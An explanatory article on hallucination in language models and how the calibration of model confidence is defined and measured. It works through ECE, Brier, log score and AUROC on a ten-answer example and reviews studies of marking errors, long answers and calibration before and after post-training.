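# Calibration of language model confidence and the limits of hallucination detection

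## What hallucination, confidence and calibration mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by generating text, and some of that text is false. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. True and false answers are equally fluent, so the wording gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Some researchers build detectors, programs that score an answer and label it correct or hallucinated. Others assign each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the chance that the answer is correct. Confidence is useful only if it matches the share of answers that are correct over many answers, a property statisticians call calibration. For example, about 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 should be correct.

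In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

If a model that has learned nothing about Kalai's birthday answers "3 July", a working detector should label the answer "hallucinated". A calibrated system would return the date with a probability near 1 in 365, the chance that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives for a blind guess at a date. Either output gives the reader reason not to rely on the date. The outputs differ more when the model is sometimes right. If it gets a certain kind of question right six times in ten, a detector still has to label each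 answer correct or hallucinated, so whoever built it has already decided how much risk the reader should accept. A confidence of 0.6 leaves that decision to the reader, who might use the answer in a pub quiz but would want to check it before taking a drug.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. The software picks a token, usually at random with likelier tokens chosen more often, and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer ends. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same question could produce three different birthdays.

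Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, only examples of fluent language to approximate. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns, but it can still produce a date in the right format.

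Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences between answers, or rewards. Developers often hope to reduce hallucinations at this stage, but it can make the model's confidence less reliable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsens their calibration even when accuracy improves.

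### Competing definitions of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models became more capable, the term came to cover factual errors in general, whether or not there was a document to compare against.

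Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the older or newer sense is used. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want the designers of every test to state what they treat as the truth (a document, a database, the world at large) and which source takes priority in a conflict. A hallucination is then any output with at least one claim that is false by that standard.

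Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use separate names instead. They call false or invented facts factuality hallucination, and conflict with the prompt, the supplied context or the answer's own logic faithfulness hallucination. Papers also use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, but these are less safe because their meanings vary between papers. In the usage that Liu and colleagues describe, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that cannot be verified from the source but may well be true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use "extrinsic" for factually wrong statements.

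Definitions also differ on whether a hallucination must be stated confidently. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the term "confabulation" and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes a human characteristic to software. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also includes a highly confident tone in its description. OpenAI uses both definitions on one page, first describing hallucinations as untrue answers that a model "confidently generates", then as "plausible but false statements", without mentioning confidence.

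The choice of definition matters when a model gives a wrong date but hedges, as in "possibly 3 July, but I am not sure". If any factual error is a hallucination, this answer is one despite the hedge. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors, meaning wrong answers given without any sign of doubt, and their proposal for hedged answers rests on that definition. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. They treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true" and want tests to distinguish the two.

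If a confident tone is part of the definition of hallucination, a developer can lower the count by adding hedges, without making any answer more accurate. If tone is not part of the definition, a wrong guess flagged as uncertain counts the same as one stated confidently. Both definitions include false statements made without hedging, which is what "hallucination" means below.

These concepts are easiest to apply to questions with checkable answers, such as a date, a name, the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. Calibration research works best on such questions because researchers must mark every answer right or wrong, so the discussion below covers only these. It excludes ambiguous questions, where a model's answers may vary because several are right.

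Hallucination is harder to judge in long text than in short answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an output states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The prize went to Jon Fosse, but Murakami does write such novels, so one sentence contains a false claim and a true one. A grader has to split the text into claims before judging it, and the test's designer has to choose how. Confidence is also harder to define, because many different texts would be acceptable and the probability of any one of them is not enough to measure it. Results on short answers therefore may not apply to a biography or a legal memo.

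### Four sources of a confidence

A model does not come with one official confidence. Researchers obtain the number in four main ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

Token probability is the most readily available source of confidence, since the model already computes it. In a multiple-choice question, the whole answer is one letter, and the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. In free text, the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the capital of France, to which a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording receives only part of the probability that goes to Paris overall, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. Using this source requires access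 to token probabilities, which some providers do not reveal.

Sampled confidence avoids the problem of wording. An evaluator asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning (often using a second model) and takes the share that agree. If seven answers in ten mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. This method needs only the model's text output, but the repeated runs take more compute. Too few runs can also inflate confidence. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, each date gets a share of one third, far above the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly. More runs do not help if the model gives the same wrong date every time, because its sampled confidence will still be 1.

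A stated confidence is one that the model writes out, as a number ("80%") or a phrase ("I am fairly sure"). It too requires only text output, and a single run is enough. Ordinary users see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it, so this is the form of confidence they rely on. But the number is itself generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that it mixes how uncertain the model is internally with how accurately its words express that uncertainty.

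The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes text. Researchers mark a set of answers right or wrong, record the activations for each answer, and train the classifier to predict the mark. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means running the model on one's own machines. Marking the answers also takes work, and a probe that works on one subject may not work on another.

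It is not settled which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that favoured stated confidence, token probability (on less common questions) or agreement among sampled answers, and presents evidence that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on three models and seven sets of questions. It treats confidence as an estimate of a model's capability on a question, not as a verdict on one response. Stated confidence did best for one model, gpt-oss-20b, while probes generally did best for the other two. A report that a model was "80% confident" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain that figure.

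### Calibration, discrimination and the single answer

A detector can use any of these confidences by labeling every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.5, as hallucinated. The label records only whether the confidence was below the threshold, so it loses most of the information in the confidence.

The same threshold can trigger abstention, in which the system declines to answer. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini answered 24% correctly and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

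A confidence threshold is useful only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the two, and it differs from calibration. Yona and colleagues describe a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. If instead every right answer had confidence 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, a threshold between the two would catch every error without flagging any right answers, but the scores would be badly calibrated because answers at 0.52 would always be right.

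Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense introduce calibration with two models that are each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence tracks correctness because it flags its errors. That advantage comes from discrimination, since a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 would also be calibrated but would flag nothing. They make the same point themselves with a constant confidence of 0.7.

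Calibration is also a property of a set of answers, whereas a label applies to one answer and can be checked against that answer alone. If a system gives an answer confidence 0.7 and the answer is wrong, that doesn't show the confidence was unsound, because about three in ten such answers should be wrong. Only a large batch of answers at 0.7 can show whether the figure was sound, and even then errors in different groups of questions can cancel out. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 0.7, and gets 45 of 50 right on geography and 25 of 50 right on birthdays. The batch is calibrated, with 70 right in total, but 0.7 is too low for geography and much too high for birthdays. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs a named set of questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues build this dependence into their definition.

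Someone who asks a single question wants to know about that one answer, which raises the question of whether a confidence can replace the label. That depends partly on how one measures the quality of a confidence, and developers publish little information about it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe the review as illustrative and say it may have missed isolated cases. Another question is whether a confidence carries information about the truth of an answer or only about how readily the model produces it.

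## How calibration is measured, worked on ten answers

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 0.9 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.3 to the other five, only one of which is right. Only B's confidences help a reader decide which answers to check. Yet A gets a perfect score on expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, and B does not.

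### Scoring the two models

Perfect calibration has an exact definition. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, require that for every confidence level $\alpha$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}=\alpha)=\alpha$$

In practice few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $b$ they compare the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$, with the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}_b$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin out of $N$ in total:

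$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two bins. In the 0.9 bin, all five answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. In the 0.3 bin, one of the five answers is right, so the gap is also 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so B's ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

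The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A's six right answers add 0.16 each to its total, and its four wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.40, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.24. B's five answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, its right answer at 0.3 adds 0.49, and its four wrong ones add 0.09 each. Its total is 0.90, for a score of 0.09. Lower scores are better, so B does much better than A.

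The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\mathrm{Log}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

On the log score, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.32, and again lower is better. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident errors. A wrong answer at confidence 1 gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score.

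Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the reported confidence $c$, and the squared term is zero only when $c=p$, so the expected score is lowest only when the model reports $p$. ECE lacks this property. A model whose true chance of being correct is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest could report 0.6 on every question and still have an expected gap of zero between confidence and accuracy.

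AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_i>c_j\mid y_i=1,y_j=0)+\tfrac12 P(c_i=c_j\mid y_i=1,y_j=0)$$

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For B, the five right answers at 0.9 rank above all four wrong ones, which gives 20 wins. The right answer at 0.3 ties with the four wrong ones, and each tie counts as half a win, which adds 2. B's AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

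A developer who wants a system to abstain below some threshold $t$ can plot a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge t],\qquad \mathrm{risk}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge t]}$$

($\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.) A can answer everything at a risk of 0.4 or answer nothing. B can also answer everything at a risk of 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.9 it answers half the questions at a risk of 0. At that threshold B also withholds one right answer, and the share of right answers lost this way grows as discrimination weakens.

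### Why the useless model has the lower ECE

The Brier score splits into three parts that explain the conflict. Group the answers by confidence, and let $o_k$ be the share of right answers in group $k$ and $\bar o$ the share overall, which is 0.6 here:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

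Reliability is the squared calibration error, and lower is better. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models.

A has a single group, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.6, so its reliability and resolution terms are both 0 and its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.24. In each of B's groups, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1, so the reliability term is 0.01. The groups' accuracies are 1.0 and 0.2, each 0.4 away from the overall 0.6, so the resolution term is 0.16. B's Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.09.

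ECE measures roughly the same thing as the reliability term and ignores resolution. A gets a perfect ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which requires no information about the individual questions. B's confidence varies between questions and is slightly off, so its calibration is 0.01 worse than A's, but its resolution is 0.16 better.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, where they simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They assigned each question a random difficulty and scored a rule that always reported a confidence of 0.5, the average chance of success. The rule had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

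The same pattern occurs in real methods. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Xia and colleagues tested a score computed from a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Averaged over 11 models, it had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.61. A probe that reads the hidden activations at the end of the answer had a much worse ECE, 0.14, so a developer choosing by ECE alone would have picked the attention score. But the probe had a higher AUROC, 0.88, and a better Brier score (0.15 against 0.20).

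AUROC, which depends only on order, ignores calibration in turn. If B divided all its confidences by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.92.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between tests. A model that gets 95% of a test right and reports 0.95 for every answer has a Brier score of 0.0475. That looks far better than B's 0.09, even though the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

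### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Model A has one point, which is on the diagonal. Model B has a point above the diagonal at 0.9, where it is underconfident, and one below at 0.3, where it is overconfident. Both of B's confidences are too close to the middle. ECE reduces the diagram to one number, which doesn't show whether the errors come from overconfidence or underconfidence.

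The ECE also depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose each model's ten confidences differ in the fourth decimal place. Very narrow bins can then separate the answers, which can change the ECE.

| Bins | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for all answers | 0 | 0 |
| Two bins, split at 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One answer per bin | 0.48 | 0.24 |

With one bin, B's errors at 0.9 and 0.3 cancel because its mean confidence is also 0.6. With one answer per bin, accuracy in each bin can only be 0 or 1, so any confidence between them adds to the ECE. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on a given set of answers. Depending on the bins, the same data give a tie, a win for A or a win for B. Two ways of drawing the bins are common. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, while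 Xia and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of answers. ECE values are hard to compare when their binning rules aren't reported.

Small samples also inflate ECE. If B's confidences were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 59% chance that all five answers at 0.9 were right, so the gap of 0.1 in that bin is unremarkable. A perfectly calibrated model that gave these ten confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.15 from chance alone, so B's 0.10 is no evidence of miscalibration.

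Root-mean-square calibration error, which some benchmarks report for frontier models, squares the gaps before averaging them:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

The root-mean-square version of ECE is 0 for A and 0.10 for B, the same as ECE, because B's two gaps are equal. If the gaps were 0 and 0.2, ECE would still be 0.10, but the root-mean-square version would rise to 0.14. It penalises a few large gaps more than many small ones and, like ECE, needs bins.

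Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$ around each confidence, so that an answer influences nearby confidence levels $t$ gradually:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

The method sets the width to the $\sigma$ at which the resulting error equals $\sigma$ itself. The result is 0 for A and just under 0.10 for B. A tiny change in one confidence can no longer push an answer across a bin boundary and make the score jump.

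### What temperature scaling can repair

B's confidences are too timid, and a standard correction called temperature scaling can fix most of that. It divides the log-odds of each confidence by a single number $T$, the temperature:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)}$$

A temperature above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident model, and a temperature below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Developers usually pick the temperature $T$ that gives the best log score on a separate set of marked answers.

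With $T=0.5$ the formula squares the odds. B's confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1, or 0.988. Its confidence of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 49, or 0.155. B's ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.03 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. Its AUROC stays at 0.92 because the ranking of the answers by confidence does not change. Changing $T$ cannot help A, because all ten of its answers move from 0.6 to the same new confidence and its AUROC remains 0.5.

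This holds exactly when the correction acts on one confidence per answer. In a multiple-choice test, developers often apply the temperature to the scores of all the options instead, which can change how the questions rank by confidence. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to the options of one question, and in another assign 0.45 to one option and 0.11 to each of the other five. It is slightly more confident in its top answer to the first question. At $T=0.5$ the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.77, which reverses the order.

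Platt scaling is similar but adds a shift to the rescaling. Xia and colleagues fitted it to the probability that models assigned to their whole answers. On PopQA it lowered the ECE from 0.39 to 0.28 and the Brier score from 0.31 to 0.25, while the AUROC stayed at 0.84. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROC again stayed the same (0.68), but the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.10, so a correction fitted on one batch of answers can make calibration slightly worse on another.

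Some corrections do damage the ranking. In binned recalibration, the evaluator replaces each confidence with the share of training-set answers in the same bin that were right. Amit and colleagues found that this gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared but lowered the AUROC. In the ten answers, for example, recalibrating B with a single bin replaces every confidence with 0.6, which turns B into A. Its ECE drops to 0, and its AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.5.

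### Errors in the marking

All of these measures assume that the answers have been marked correctly. With thousands of answers, a program does the marking, and its errors can raise or lower a score. Suppose the program wrongly rejects B's one right answer at 0.3. B now appears to have five right answers at 0.9 and five wrong ones at 0.3, so its AUROC rises to a perfect 1.00 while its ECE doubles to 0.20. If the program instead rejects one of the right answers at 0.9, the AUROC falls to 0.80.

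Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such errors matter most. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence, their formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a+b-1)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

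With both shares at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.92 is measured as 0.83 and a perfect 1.00 as 0.90. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate "noisy but unbiased", which is slightly too favourable, since every score moves towards 0.5. But random errors shrink every method's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the better method still scores higher in a large enough sample. If the errors are related to the confidence, a worse method can score higher.

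Answer length creates such a relation. Many evaluations mark an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. One such score, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words are missing from the reference, and a cut-off of 0.5 marks it wrong. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers also tend to get lower confidence. The marking program and the confidence method therefore penalise the same long answers, and their agreement looks like an ability to detect errors.

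To see how much this affects real evaluations, Santilli and colleagues ran eight confidence methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question sets, changing only how they marked the answers, which they did in seven ways, from word overlap to a second language model as judge. The ranking of the confidence methods changed with the marking. Answer length alone, used as the confidence score, was competitive under word-overlap marking but came last when a language model was the judge.

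People also marked 450 answers, with four judgements for each. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.83 to 0.86 between people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between people and the language model judge. It was 0 between people and ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, which at least four earlier papers had used. This was partly because the prompt asked for a complete sentence, and the same cut-off might do better on one-word answers.

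Answer length had a rank correlation of −0.7 with some of the word-overlap scores, about 0 with the language model judge's marks, and −0.9 with the probability of the whole answer. A probe could also pick up the length bias from its training labels. A probe trained on word-overlap marks had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while one trained on the judge's marks had no correlation with it.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language model judges, provided that researchers check their judgments against people's for each new task. Their own check covered only answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a larger model from the same family. They warn that a judge that is also part of the confidence method could bring back the problem, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

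### Rewording the prompt and the answer

ECE and AUROC are averages over questions, so even when the correctness marks contain no errors, they do not show whether a confidence changes for irrelevant reasons. If a method gives a confidence of 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "It's Paris", at least one of the two is wrong. Xia and colleagues propose three further measures, none of which requires correctness marks.

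Robustness measures how consistent the confidence is when the prompt is reworded. Each question is asked with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and only the cases where the answers have the same meaning are kept. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across those cases, averaged over questions. Stability applies the same formula to ten answers sampled from one fixed prompt, using the largest group of answers that agree in meaning. In the Paris example, the standard deviation is 0.3, so that question contributes 0.7 to the stability average. Sensitivity instead requires answers with different meanings to get different confidence. It compares the typical difference in confidence between answers with the most common meaning and answers with the rarest meaning to the typical difference among answers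 with the most common meaning.

The evaluation covered ten confidence methods, 11 models and four sets of factual questions, and GPT-4o judged which answers had the same meaning. On SciQ and PopQA, robustness and stability ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Sensitivity was never above 0.25 and was below 0.10 for most methods. With sensitivity this low, confidence barely changes when the answer changes from Paris to Rome, so it is little help in choosing between them.

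The high scores are less impressive than they look. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the stability scale effectively starts at 0.5, and a random method scored 0.72 in the simulation. The sensitivity formula ignores the direction of the change, so a method that always gave the wrong answer higher confidence would score well. The comparison also leaves out sampled confidence, because the new measures rely on repeated answers.

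The least sensitive method was a classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer exists. Because it never processes the answer, it had to score 1.00 on stability and 0.00 on sensitivity. It still had the best average rank when Xia and colleagues combined all their measures. Whether its insensitivity is a fault depends on what the confidence is meant to describe.

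### One response or the model's ability

A model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* therefore separates response calibration, which concerns a single answer, from capability calibration, which concerns the model's chance of success on the question, and gives each its own Brier score. For a response the target is the mark, 0 or 1. For capability it is $\mu_i$, the share of right answers the model would give to question $i$ over unlimited attempts:

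$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{capability}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-\mu_i)^2$$

If the confidence depends only on the question, the expected response score is the capability score plus the average of $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, the variance that comes from sampling. This follows from the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper.

Model A's capability Brier score depends on how it would do on repeated attempts. If it would get each of the ten questions right on 60% of attempts, its confidence of 0.6 is exactly right for every question and its capability score is 0. Its Brier score of 0.24 then comes entirely from chance in the single attempts. If it would always get the same six questions right and the same four wrong, sampling adds no variance and its capability score is 0.24. Grading one answer per question cannot distinguish these cases. In both, A's confidence is 0.6 for every answer, so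 it doesn't help identify the four wrong ones.

Evaluators can estimate $\mu_i$ only by repeating the question. The experiments used 100 attempts per question, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.05. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, success rates ranged from 0 to 1 both for questions it first answered wrong and for those it first answered right.

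Capability is the better target for predicting what happens with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance $\mu$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\mu)^k$. At $\mu=0.6$, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 97%. Someone who knows only that one attempt failed would have to predict 0 for any number of further attempts. On MATH-500's competition problems, predicting Qwen3-8B's success from whether one response was correct gave a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64. A probe that read only the question did better, with errors of 0.047 and 0.013.

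According to the paper, response calibration suits someone who has to judge a single answer, as chatbot users usually do. Capability calibration suits a developer deciding how many attempts to give a model at a question, or which model to send it to. A confidence estimate that scores well for one purpose may score poorly for the other, so researchers comparing methods need to state which type of calibration they are testing.

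### Long answers

Amit and colleagues avoided splitting free text into claims by building SALT, a benchmark in which a program generates each task and computes its only acceptable answer. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code, working out which logical variables are true and translating DNA sequences by a fixed rule. The program marks each atom (the smallest meaningful unit, such as one number in a matrix) by exact match, and it can also mark whole lines.

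When each answer has many parts, AUROC has two versions. Macro-AUROC compares right and wrong parts across all answers, while micro-AUROC compares only parts of the same answer. Suppose a model writes two answers of ten parts each. It gives every part of the easy answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets nine right, then gives every part of the hard answer 0.3 and gets two right. The macro-AUROC is 0.85 because the model gave the harder answer lower confidence. The micro-AUROC is 0.5 because the confidences within each answer are all equal, so they can't help a reader find the errors in either answer.

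Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models. For many of them, the micro-AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7, at best modestly better than guessing. Macro-AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for atoms, so the confidences identified bad rows better than the bad numbers in them. Calibration was more stable between the two levels, but it could vary within an answer. When they used the uncorrected average token probability as the confidence, the ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answer to over 0.5 near the end, a change that a single ECE for the whole answer would hide.

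They also compared ordinary models with matched versions trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy and lowered ECE but also lowered AUROC. The improvement in ECE disappeared once they accounted for the higher accuracy, which suggests that reasoning did not separately improve calibration. The size of the fall in AUROC is unclear because the main text gives 23.3%, while an appendix gives medians of about 5% for reasoning models and about 12% when the prompt also asks them to reason step by step.

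Checking against exact answers avoids the judge's mistakes, but the evaluator still has to choose a marking rule. SALT compares parts by position, so if a model leaves out one item near the start of a list, every later item is marked wrong even if it is correct. High confidence in those items then lowers the AUROC. Amit and colleagues tried a more lenient rule that lines up matching items, and accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They defend the strict rule, arguing that a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error, but say the rule is one possible reason for the weak results on atoms. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary prose. The ranking of confidence methods on SALT agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

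## Apple's 2025 study of when models are calibrated without being trained for it

Early language models did badly on these measures. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) checked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 matched their accuracy on questions, and called the answer "a relatively emphatic no". Later and larger models did better. By November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple had evidence that base models of almost any size are calibrated when they answer briefly, without being trained to be. Their proposed explanation gives reasons to expect that post-training and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration.

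### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, they used the probability a model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

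Kadavath and colleagues tried two other confidence measures for free-text answers. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it is shown an answer it wrote and asked whether it is true. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and code, and it improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, how often its sampled answers would be right. After training on trivia only, P(IK) still helped to pick out the mathematics and code questions that the model could answer, but its calibration on them was poor.

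OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared a model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the base model's letter probabilities closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, training on a reward learned from people's preferences), the match was much worse. Lost knowledge probably didn't cause this, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similarly poor calibration in their own RLHF models and found that a single temperature adjustment corrected most of it on several tests.

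In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked post-trained models to state their confidence. Most providers hid token probabilities, so the researchers compared the stated confidence with a confidence estimated from ten sampled answers per question, which they call the model's conditional probability. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.14 with sampled confidence to 0.07 with stated confidence. On SciQ, asking for a single guess and its confidence hardly helped, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped a great deal.

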